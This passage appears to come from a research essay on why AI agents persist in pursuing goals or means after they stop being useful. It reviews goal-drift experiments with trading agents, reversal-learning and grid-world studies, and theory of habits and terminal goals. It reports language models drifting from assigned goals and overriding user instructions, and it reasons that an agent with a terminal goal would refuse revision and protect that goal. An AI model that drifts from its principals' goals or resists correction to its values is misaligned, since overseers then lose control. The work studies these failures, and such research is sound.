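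The agents, especially GPT-4o mini, may have kept pursuing profit because they had not noticed that the firm had reached $5 billion. When the experimenters asked each agent what its goal was at the end of the runs with added pressure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a goal that conflicted with the assigned one, while GPT-4o mini did in most runs. GPT-4o mini may have adopted profit as its goal, or it may have thought that the temporary phase was not over. Asking it how much money the firm managed would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

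The design also can't show that profit had become a terminal goal. The system prompt instructed the agent to pursue profit, so the agent may have pursued it only as the first of two instructions, never as a means. The experimenters didn't offer the agent an unfamiliar way to make money, which it should have taken if it had come to want profit.

### Taking over another agent's record

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with models from 2025: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ran the last two with and without extended reasoning, which the model writes out before it acts. When the assigned goal was profit and the agent received messages urging it to care about the environment, all of these models kept to their goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations, while GPT-4o mini, included for comparison,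 did not keep to its goal.

The researchers then gave the newer models a record in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and let them take over for ten steps. Without extended reasoning, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved even further from the assigned goal. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. The newer models had stayed on course with their own records, so GPT-4o mini's record must have made the difference, though it affected some models much less than others.

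In another version, the temporary goal was low emissions and the final goal was profit, the reverse of the earlier design. Unlike GPT-4o mini, the newer models consistently recognised when to switch. But when they continued from a record of GPT-4o mini's 32 steps in the temporary phase and the ten steps after it, only GPT-5.1 consistently got back to the right portfolio within ten steps. Most of the others put new money into profitable stocks but kept the environmental stocks they already had.

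This pattern is evidence against the agent being unaware of the switch or having a new terminal goal. If it had come to want low emissions for their own sake, it should have spent its new money on that goal. The agent seems instead to have failed to undo its earlier actions. Misreading the instructions can cause the same failure. In the experiment without a temporary goal, GPT-5-mini consistently returned to its goal when the system prompt said that the budget included stocks the agent already held, but struggled to do so when the prompt left this out. Menon and colleagues included this statement in the version with a temporary goal, so a misunderstanding is a less likely explanation there.

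Another test came close to the comparison with a fresh conversation. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, the experimenters rewrote its system prompt to make low emissions the goal, without announcing the change or removing the agent's earlier record. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning did so in most runs. Qwen3 consistently kept pursuing profit, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning. These models may have overlooked the change, or noticed it and followed the record anyway. During the last ten steps, the agent also received messages pressing it to pursue profit, so the test needs a control in which the agent has the new goal and the same messages but no earlier record.

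Giving little weight to the system prompt does not seem to explain why some models persist. Menon and colleagues tested this by following the system prompt with a user message that set the opposite goal. Qwen3 obeyed the system prompt more often than any model except the two GPT models, yet it was among the most prone to drift. The Gemini models usually obeyed the user, even though they had switched reliably when the system prompt changed.

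The effect also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, nearly all the models recovered after taking over the record of an agent that had drifted. Only Qwen3 had notable trouble when there was no temporary goal, and only Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning failed to recover fully when there was one. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue is easier than managing a portfolio. They ran only five simulations per condition in the emergency room, compared with ten in the trading task.

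### When the better option changes

Unlike the trading agents, which had instructions for what to do after the change, an agent in reversal learning has to infer from its results that the options have swapped. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, had models choose between two planets, E and V, where each visit won or lost 100 gold coins. At first E won 80 percent of the time and V 20 percent. In a second state these odds were reversed, and in a third both planets won half the time. The state changed once the model had chosen the planet that counted as correct in at least seven of its last ten rounds, or after 16 rounds if it had not. The states followed a fixed cycle in one version and came in random order in the other.

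The models were DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, all from late 2025. Each model played 200 games of each version, with 250 rounds per game. The prompt included every earlier choice and result, and a warning that the better planet could change several times. The model had to answer with only a single letter.

| Player | Order of states | Switched planet after a loss | Rounds spent on the old planet after a change |
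|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fixed | 3.5% | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Random | 3.8% | 27.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Fixed | 23.5% | 7.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Random | 21.0% | 10.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | Fixed | 24.1% | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | Random | 20.9% | 10.9 |
| People | Separate task | 49.5% | 2.9 |

After a win, the models chose the same planet again more than 93 percent of the time. Some persistence after a loss is sensible, because even the better planet loses one round in five. But a player who left after two losses in a row would spend an average of only 2.8 rounds on the old planet after its chance of winning fell from 80 to 20 percent, which is about how long the people took to leave.

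No state lasted more than 16 rounds, so DeepSeek must often have stayed with one planet through a whole state and into the next. With the fixed cycle, it won 84 of 250 rounds and GPT-5.2 won 120, while choosing at random would win 125 on average. A player can do worse than chance because the game changes the odds soon after the player settles on the better planet, so a player who is slow to switch can spend most rounds on the worse one.

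Wang and colleagues conclude that random order made the models persist longer even though the models won more. Part of the longer persistence may come from how they measured it. In random order, E can be the better choice, then have even odds, then be better again. Under their definition, staying with E then counts as persistence, although E is the right choice again. By my calculation, this applies to about a quarter of the changes to a state in which one planet is better.

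To explain the choices, they fitted a cached-value model. Each planet's value Q starts at 0, and each visit moves it part of the way toward 1 after a win or −1 after a loss, with separate learning rates for wins and losses. The probability of choosing E is

1 / (1 + e^(−β(Q_E − Q_V))),

so a larger β means that the player follows small differences in value more strictly.

With the fixed cycle, DeepSeek's estimated learning rate was 0.42 for wins and 0.026 for losses. Suppose it values the old planet at 0.6 and the other at −0.6, their average results before the change. At a rate of 0.026, the old planet's value would fall to −0.6 after 53 losses without a win. Gemini's rate for losses was 0.26, so five losses would be enough. But Gemini's β was 7.4, compared with 1.3 for people. If one planet's value is 0.3 higher, Gemini chooses it about 90 percent of the time and people about 60 percent,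 so Gemini seldom tries the alternative.

After each result, a second learning model also updates the value of the planet the player didn't choose, moving it in the opposite direction by a fraction κ of the usual amount. A win on E, for example, lowers the value of V. With the fixed cycle, κ was 0.85 for Gemini and 0.88 for GPT-5.2, compared with 0.55 for DeepSeek and 0.40 for people. A player with a high κ rates the alternative poorly after a run of wins and has to revise both values when the odds change.

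These learning rates summarise how each model used the list of results in its prompt, not changes to the network, because the weights were fixed and every game started with an empty record. A lasting preference for one planet can't explain the persistence, since the old planet was sometimes E and sometimes V. In separate checks, the models also learned about equally well with other letters and with the options in reverse order.

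The study can't separate stale value estimates from repetition. Neither learning model includes a tendency to repeat earlier choices regardless of reward, and Wang and colleagues warn that such a tendency could show up as a high β. An experimenter could test for it by giving the agent a made-up record, such as forty visits to E with twenty wins and ten visits to V with eight wins. An agent that compares values should choose V, and one that copies the most frequent letter should choose E. Letting the language models reason in writing might reduce the persistence, as it did for some of the trading agents.

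### A key without a door

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested whether an agent would fetch an object it didn't need. The agent, OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-OSS-20B, moved through a small grid toward a goal square and was told to take as few steps as possible. The prompt showed the whole current grid as text and whether the agent was carrying a key, but it didn't list earlier moves, so the agent had no record of its own behaviour to copy.

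When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. When the experimenters removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs. It made few wasted moves, but three quarters of them went toward the key. Some keys may have been on a shortest path, where picking them up required no detour, so the agent may have gone out of its way in fewer than 17 percent of runs.

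In a third grid, two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a key on it. The agent picked up the key in 67 percent of runs. It reached the goal in 71 percent of runs, compared with 76 percent in the same grid without a key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions didn't always override this association.

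If they are right, the cause is in the weights, and a fresh conversation would make no difference. But the prompt may also have contributed. Even when the grid had no door, it explained at length how keys open doors and stressed that the agent must pick up the key first. Running the same grids with an object that the instructions don't mention would show how much of the effect comes from the wording.

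The agent could see that there was no door, so ignorance is a less likely explanation than in the trading experiments, though the agent may have misread the grid. A liking for keys, a rule of going to any key, and a stored value for keys all remain possible. In the grid with two equal paths, even a slight preference would determine which path the agent takes. Moving the key further from the shortest path, one square at a time, would measure how many extra steps the agent will take to reach it, just as raising the payment behind the right door measures how much a token is worth to an agent.

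In the plain task without keys, Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small programs that read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. One probe classified each square as containing the agent, the goal, a wall or open space, and was right about 70 percent of the time. On average it placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions, but it often missed walls.

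The experimenters then worked out the best moves on the map that the probe had recovered. On average, 58 percent of the agent's moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on this map. Many of its mistakes may therefore have come from an inaccurate internal representation of the grid and not from a failure to pursue the goal. Other probes partly predicted the agent's upcoming moves. Their accuracy for the next move was 41.5 percent before the model reasoned about the problem and 66.5 percent afterwards, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The map was harder to recover after the reasoning than before it.

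This evidence suggests that the model uses some picture of its surroundings and plans at least a little ahead, but it doesn't explain the detours for keys. The probes had no category for keys, so they can't show whether the model's picture included a key on the agent's path. They also show only that the information is present. When the experimenters copied internal activity from a run with a different agent or goal position into a single layer of the network, the agent's move never changed in 456 attempts, but it did change when they copied the activity into all layers at once.

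### A preference trained into the weights

The trading and planet experiments gave the agents their goals in the prompt. In a 2026 experiment, Han and colleagues instead trained a preference into the weights of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Williams (2026) describes the experiment in *Do bots feel bad?*, a review of the evidence for states like pleasure and pain in language models. Han and colleagues trained the model to move through mazes whose squares showed emojis with no obvious good or bad meaning. One emoji brought a reward, another a penalty, and a third a very small penalty.

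After training, Han and colleagues averaged the model's internal activity over runs that ended on the penalised emoji and subtracted the average over other runs. They did the same for the rewarded emoji. The two differences pointed in nearly opposite directions, as if the model had one scale running from bad to good. Activity toward the good end was also associated with correct answers to unrelated problems, such as mathematics questions. Pushing the activity toward the bad end made the model backtrack and refuse more often. It had the same effect on copies that had never seen the mazes, so they concluded that training had linked the emojis to a scale that already existed.

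A preference of this kind should survive a fresh conversation. Williams argues that the scale might reflect a desire, a judgement that something is valuable, or a belief about whether the model has got what it wanted. The main gap for the question of means and ends is that the rewarded emoji was never a means to anything else in the mazes. An experimenter could make the emoji open a door to a reward, then remove the reward. The scale would then provide an internal measure of whether the emoji still registered as good, alongside the agent's choice to keep going to it or stop.

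### No full devaluation test yet

No published study appears to have run a full devaluation test on a language-model agent, with a separate step that reduces the outcome's value and then a test without feedback. The trading agents saw the results of their trades. The planet players saw every win and loss, and the coins never lost their value. The grid agent hadn't learned during the experiment that keys led to anything, and Han and colleagues didn't devalue their emoji. The experiment that Schulz and Scheuber proposed would fill this gap.

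Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, list devaluation among the tests of goal-directedness in people, but they gave language models other tasks. They queried models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and compared how well each model did with how well it could have done by fully using its abilities, which they estimated from simpler subtasks. This comparison is useful for studies of persistence, since an agent that fails to sell its old stocks may just be bad at managing a portfolio.

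Two of Everitt and colleagues' additional measures show why persistence alone is hard to interpret. In one, the agent could measure a block's height any number of times, and more measurements counted as a sign of goal-directedness. They acknowledge that a model can get stuck repeating the same output, so the count doesn't distinguish deliberate from habitual behaviour. In the other, a tower of blocks fell while the agent was building it, and trying again counted as goal-directed. If the tower were bound to fall every time, rebuilding it would be persistence in a useless means.

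Unlike a test on rats, a devaluation test on a language model would also need to ask for each choice in a separate copy of the same conversation. The model reads its own earlier answers, so in a single conversation it would have nine examples to copy by the tenth choice, even if the experimenter hid all the results. The test could then create the habit it is meant to detect. The experimenter would also have to repeat the test on current models, because all the agents in these experiments ran on models from 2025 or earlier, and the newer of those models often persisted less than GPT-4o mini.

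## What changes as the agent becomes more capable

The newer language models in the trading experiments usually persisted less than GPT-4o mini, so agents may stop pursuing useless means as they become more capable. Whether they do depends on why they persist and which abilities improve.

An agent can become more capable by training longer on the same task, by getting a better model of the world, by computing more when it chooses, or by learning to examine and revise its own dispositions. It can make one of these gains without the others. For example, an agent with frozen weights that gets more time to think still knows only what it knew before, and an agent with an excellent world model may not have time to use it.

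### Four kinds of gain

The table shows how each gain affects the token agent after the exchange has closed. The last row describes the planner that searches as far as the token and then relies on a stored value of 8.

| Why it goes left | Longer training | Better model | More computation per choice | Examining its dispositions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know of the closure | Needs more evidence to stop | May work out that the exchange has closed | Helps only if it already has the evidence | Little effect |
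| Terminal goal | Continues as before, unless training adds to the goal | Gets more tokens | Gets more tokens | Protects the goal |
| Habit | Stronger, up to a limit | Little effect | Planning can override the habit | Can break the habit |
| Reward-trained policy | Much harder to change | Little effect | Little effect, unless the network also plans | Can change if it can retrain itself |
| Stored value for the token | Continues as before | Gets more useless tokens | Stops once its search passes the token | Can discard the value |

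Longer training strengthens a habit only up to a point, because habit strength can't rise above 1. With the earlier numbers, if the left door is locked as soon as the exchange closes, an agent that has practised for five rounds loses its preference for that door after two locked rounds. After twenty rounds of practice it takes five locked rounds, and after two thousand it still takes five. A reward-trained policy keeps getting harder to change. The earlier one, which went left 99 percent of the time, needed about a thousand rounds to become as likely to go right as left, and at 99.9 percent it would need about ten thousand. The planner that doesn't know of the closure also becomes a little slower to give up. If long experience has taught it that the chance of a closure is 0.1 percent, not 1 percent, it changes doors after four failed swaps instead of three.

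A better model can restart a pursuit that had ended. Suppose the right door gives a reward of 3. An agent that values a token at 2 for its own sake, and knows only about the left door, will choose the right door. If it then learns of the button that gives two tokens, each press is worth 4 to it, so it goes back to collecting tokens. A planner with a stored value of 8 for a token will also use the button, because learning better ways to get tokens doesn't correct the stored value. Some planners in the LoCA experiments failed in this way, with a correct model but out-of-date stored values.

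Extra computation helps a planner only when its search reaches the point where something has changed. In the original task, looking two steps ahead instead of one is enough. If a token bought a voucher and the counter that exchanged vouchers for the prize had closed, the planner would have to look three steps ahead, and going from one step to two would make no difference. An agent's behaviour may stay the same through several improvements and then change suddenly.

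An agent that can revise its dispositions could break its habit by locking the left door itself for five rounds, or discard its stored value of 8 after tracing it to the time when the exchange was open. A terminal goal is different, because the agent judges any revision by the goals it has now. With ten rounds left, an agent that values each token at 2 expects 20 from tokens and would get only 10 from the right door, so it should refuse to stop valuing tokens unless somebody offers it more than 10 in return.

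### Whether recomputation removes stale values

If stale values were the only cause of persistence, one might expect capability to cure it. The argument goes like this:

1. An agent caches a value in order to save computation.
2. A capable agent notices when a cached value no longer fits the facts.
3. Once it has noticed, it recomputes the value and acts on the result.
4. So a sufficiently capable agent doesn't persist because of a cached value.

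This is roughly how Yudkowsky thinks an agent should treat its stored values. But caching remains useful even to capable agents. If an agent has ten options at each step, every further step of search takes ten times as much computation, so a million times more computation adds only six steps. In the discussion of his essay *Value Formation*, which is about how an agent's goals develop, Thane Ruthenis agrees that a capable planner still uses a cached plan when it expects the plan to work. The planner also has to decide how long to think, and an agent that deliberated slowly about everything would lose fights. A trained network may never have decided to take a shortcut, and may have no record that its stored value is a shortcut.

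Noticing a failure also has a cost. Suppose the agent saves its tokens to spend later, so no failed swap alerts it. Asking whether the exchange is still open costs c, the exchange closes with probability q in any round, and each round spent on useless tokens loses the payment of 1. An agent that asks every n rounds pays c/n per round for asking. When the exchange closes, about n/2 rounds pass before the agent finds out, which costs qn/2 per round on average. The total is lowest when

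n = √(2c/q).

With c = 0.05 and q = 0.001, the best policy is to ask every ten rounds and collect about five useless tokens before finding out that the exchange has closed. If the agent gave up only a quarter as much to ask each question, it would still collect half as many useless tokens. If exchanges closed a hundred times less often, the agent would do best to ask every hundred rounds. A capable agent may also have better uses for its time, so it would give up more by asking each question.

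Some agents never get the information they need to abandon a useless means. In *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), researchers distorted agents' rewards during training to produce patterns that resemble psychiatric disorders, then removed the distortions. Patterns that depended on a continuing distortion disappeared, but avoidance continued because the safe policy kept working and the agents never encountered evidence that would have changed it. A better learner that behaved the same way would also lack that evidence.

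An agent may also need to know its own abilities to recognize that a means is useless. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, studied language models that call external tools when they don't need to. One model, Qwen3-8B, averaged 2.2 calls per question on questions it usually got right without tools. Zeng and colleagues suggest that models misjudge what they know. If so, the tool works, but the model doesn't recognize that it can answer without it.

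Even an agent that notices a means has become useless may keep pursuing it. The newer trading agents often identified the right goal but kept the wrong stocks. In the model by Daw and colleagues, cached values can control behavior when they are more certain than the planner's estimates, even if the planner is right. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length fall back on familiar ways of solving a problem and override a user's instructions, especially unusual ones. Extra reasoning doesn't help much if the model uses it to work through the familiar solution.

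An agent can be skilled at a task without being able to adapt when the task changes. Centaur is a language model trained on records of people's choices, including choices in a game where the better option changes. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested it on a game with two options whose payoffs reversed after 50 rounds. Its preference shifted only weakly, with a lot of variation between runs, and in some runs it didn't shift at all. Even a simple model that mostly repeats one choice, built for comparison, predicted play in the reversal game reasonably well. A model can therefore score well at predicting choices without learning to respond to the change.

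The argument from recomputation is strongest for an agent that sees its failures, can check with little effort, and whose planner controls its actions. An agent that swaps its tokens every round and plans far enough ahead to include the prize meets all three conditions.

### Evidence from larger and longer-trained models

*TIDE* (2026) measured how often language-model agents get stuck repeating actions that have failed. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had a loop ratio of 32 percent in FrozenLake, a game about crossing a frozen lake. Within each family of models, the larger ones looped significantly less. These agents could see their failures, so recomputing an action's value should stop this kind of persistence. But Arghal and colleagues warn that consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability instead of a lack of goal-directedness. A small model may repeat a failed move because it can't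 find another one.

Longer training had the opposite effect in experiments by Zeng and colleagues. They counted tool calls on easy maths questions, which the models got right at least half the time without tools. Models from the leading developers averaged 0.53 calls per question, open-source models 0.86, and models trained by reinforcement learning to use tools 1.42. Calls rose by 65 percent during this reinforcement learning, which rewarded only the final answer and so did not penalise unnecessary calls. When the researchers also rewarded efficiency, calls fell by 67 percent in a model with 7 billion parameters and by 61 percent in one with 32 billion, with no loss of accuracy. Size had no consistent effect. The larger Qwen3 model made fewer calls than the smaller one (0.37 against 0.56), but the larger model in the older Qwen2.5 family made more (1.47 against 1.03).

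A means can also become useless when the problem changes but still looks the same. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) took 30 riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so no trick is needed. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were right 84.9 percent of the time on the riddles and 50.7 percent on the altered versions. People were right 50.5 percent of the time on the riddles and 80.5 percent on the altered versions. About 91 percent of the models' mistakes on the altered versions came from looking for a trick that wasn't there.

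Answering an altered riddle as if it were the original resembles a habit, since the cue remains after the reason for the response has gone. Practice seems to strengthen this tendency, because models that had memorised a riddle were more likely to get its altered version wrong. Greater capability did not reliably prevent these errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop in accuracy, but Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest. All nine models answered without extended reasoning, so more computation might have helped.

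Repetition within a conversation also increased persistence. Menon and colleagues found that the newer models they tested generally drifted more after pursuing a temporary goal for 32 steps than for 16. Arike and colleagues found that the older models described their goal less accurately at the end the longer they had pursued the temporary one. When the models were under no pressure to drift, their inaccurate descriptions usually mixed the temporary goal with the original one.

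Unwanted dispositions may be harder to remove from larger models. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) reports that a model with 3 billion parameters gained more from a period of training without reward than one with 7 billion. The paper suggests that weaker models have less stable policies, which training can alter more easily. If so, a larger model might be quicker to recognize a useless means when reading about it, yet need more training to stop pursuing it.

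These experiments support the narrow claim that larger models repeat visible failures less. They can't show whether the models had stale values, habits or goals, because none of the experiments was a full devaluation test. The newest models tested date from early 2026 and have since had successors.

### How reflection can turn a habit into a goal

An agent that examines its habits may adopt them as goals instead of dropping them. In Ruthenis's account, the agent starts as a set of heuristics, simple rules that recommend an action in response to some part of the world. Evolution or training favored these rules because they tended to bring reward, but the agent doesn't know why they work. Training then adds a general-purpose search, which takes a description of a desired state and finds actions that bring it about.

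Ruthenis thinks training won't aim the agent's search directly at reward, because training improves the agent in small steps, and bypassing the heuristics would discard what they encode about what works. So the search at first serves the heuristics, and the agent gradually learns to use it to reverse-engineer them. The agent observes when each heuristic acts, imagines how it would respond in other situations, and infers what outcome it seems to aim at. The agent can then pursue that outcome directly, including in situations that the heuristic doesn't cover.

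An agent that infers a goal from its own rules or habits usually infers something more immediate than reward. Rules for playing chess well refer only to chess, whatever the reason for rewarding wins in training, so an agent that studies its own rules will conclude that it wants to win at chess. Likewise, a token agent with a habit of going left might notice that the habit always produces a token and conclude that it wants tokens. It would then press the button, look behind the curtain and buy the key, none of which the habit could have made it do.

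Ruthenis calls the next stage value compilation. The agent looks for a single goal that would explain several others, adopts it, and then cares about the originals only as ways to reach it. Ruthenis imagines a vain man who grew up enjoying expensive cars and silk pillows, decides that he really values signs of high status, and from then on would trade the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne. If the token agent realizes that tokens were for prizes, it will adopt prizes as its goal and drop tokens when the exchange closes. Reflection can therefore preserve a useless means or remove it, depending on how far the agent looks along the chain from means to ends.

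The order of events matters too. Ruthenis describes someone who enjoys pictures of spiders and facts about them, decides that she likes spiders, then moves to a country full of them and finds that they frighten her. She may settle on liking spiders from a distance, but if she had been equally exposed to the pictures, the facts and real spiders from the start, she might have ended up with much milder feelings. Similarly, a token agent that examines its habit while the exchange is open can see that tokens lead to prizes, but one that begins after the exchange closes and has no record of the prizes will find only tokens.

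McDougall's objection to Allport also applies here, because people practise many routines without coming to love them. Ruthenis accepts that even a heuristic for folding blankets is a potential value, but thinks it is too weak to influence the final goals much.

One reader of the essay thought that Ruthenis relied too much on what a selection process would favour, and saw no reason for the heuristics to lose control to the search. If the search remains their tool, an agent with a habit of going left will plan how to get tokens only when something triggers the habit. The reader also objected to the assumption that the search gets as close as possible to its target, since someone who wants ice cream within three hours doesn't spend all her money on sending friends to different shops for it. Ruthenis replied that the search also has to save time and effort, and that his account would work without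 this assumption.

Another reader asked why processes that already pursue a goal would let value compilation replace it. Ruthenis answered that most of them deal only with the present situation, as an urge to escape death does, and wouldn't defend themselves against future changes. He granted that some do resist, as when people refuse to give up moral rules for a theory that promises more good overall. He expects other parts of the agent to protect useful heuristics, since quick reactions matter in a fight. An agent that reflects may therefore keep some habits on purpose.

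Ruthenis offers no experiments, but his account could be tested on the token agent. The experimenter could tell an agent with a habit of going left that the exchange has closed, check that it understands, and let it study the record of its own behaviour. If it then presses the button that gives tokens, and an identical copy that hasn't studied the record doesn't, reflection has probably given it a new goal. Ruthenis expects such a goal to be easier to undo in a model with frozen weights, because the original heuristics don't change and the model can go back to them. People, by contrast, form new habits around a goal they have adopted, and those habits help keep it in place.

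### Managed and unmanaged goals

One writer, replying to Ngo's doubts about terminal goals, proposed replacing "instrumental" and "terminal" with "managed" and "unmanaged". Suppose an agent wants caffeine and starts a process to get coffee, but the coffee machine is broken, so the agent settles for tea. It doesn't want the coffee process to keep steering it to a café, so it manages the process by inspecting it, limiting the options it can consider and shutting it down when necessary. An unmanaged goal has nothing above it that can do this. Goals can be managed to different degrees, though the writer has observed that they tend to cluster loosely near the two ends.

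On this view, an agent persists when it no longer controls the process that gets tokens, and the effect of greater capability depends on which part improves. Better planning inside that process makes it harder to stop, while better monitoring by the rest of the agent makes it easier to stop. But the writer thinks that closely managed processes perform worse, because rules that block a few bad options also block many good ones. The agent can instead choose processes that prefer to cooperate and so need less control.

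The proposal is useful for an agent with separate parts, such as a planner and a habit, because it raises the question of which part can stop the other. But how an agent manages a desire doesn't determine why it has that desire. A person who loves chocolate for its own sake may still keep it out of the house. A planner that recalculates every choice has no separate token-seeking process to manage, yet it wants tokens only for the prizes they buy. "Terminal" and "instrumental" still mark a difference in what would make the person and the planner stop.

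### Comparing the risks

An agent that wants tokens for their own sake will pursue them competently in situations its designers never tested, and will find more ways to do so as it learns. An agent with a habit wastes 1 per round at the two doors, and repainting the doors or locking one may be enough to stop it. Other things being equal, the terminal goal is the greater risk, and the difference grows as the agent becomes more capable.

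The danger also depends on how strongly the agent values the means and how much harm a single action can do. A planner with a stale value of 8 for a token will give up seven times as much for the key to the left door as a planner with a terminal reward of 2. The stale planner is therefore more dangerous until enough of its swaps have failed, and it stays more dangerous if its weights are frozen. A weak terminal goal may do no harm, since an agent that values a token at 0.5 takes the right door once it knows that the exchange has closed. A habit can do serious damage in a single action, for example when an agent that routinely deletes old files because backups have always existed does so after the backups stop.

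Hägele and colleagues tried to measure which kind of failure becomes more common as models improve. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same questions many times and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far a model's typical answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. The model's incoherence is the share of its error that comes from variance. Incoherence is 0 for a model that gives the same wrong answer every time and close to 1 for a model whose wrong answers scatter around the right one.

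Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. Incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions and tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy. A larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. They conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

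Their measure can't separate a habit from a terminal goal, because an agent that goes left every time has no variance in either case. If the trend holds, persistence of every kind should account for a smaller share of capable models' errors on hard tasks. Results from the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task suggest that this prediction may not hold for tasks that change. In that task, the player has to discover a sorting rule that later changes without warning. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), a language model's most common error in every version of the task was sticking to the old rule. As models improve, they may lose careless mistakes first, so that most of their remaining errors come from persistence.

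Hägele and colleagues also believe that the training objectives behind their tasks were close to what the designers intended. They expect bias to dominate as models become more capable if designers reward the wrong thing, and rewarding a means is one way to do that. In the example from Marklund and colleagues, even a small reward for the means made staying at the means permanently the best policy, and a more capable learner would only find that policy sooner.
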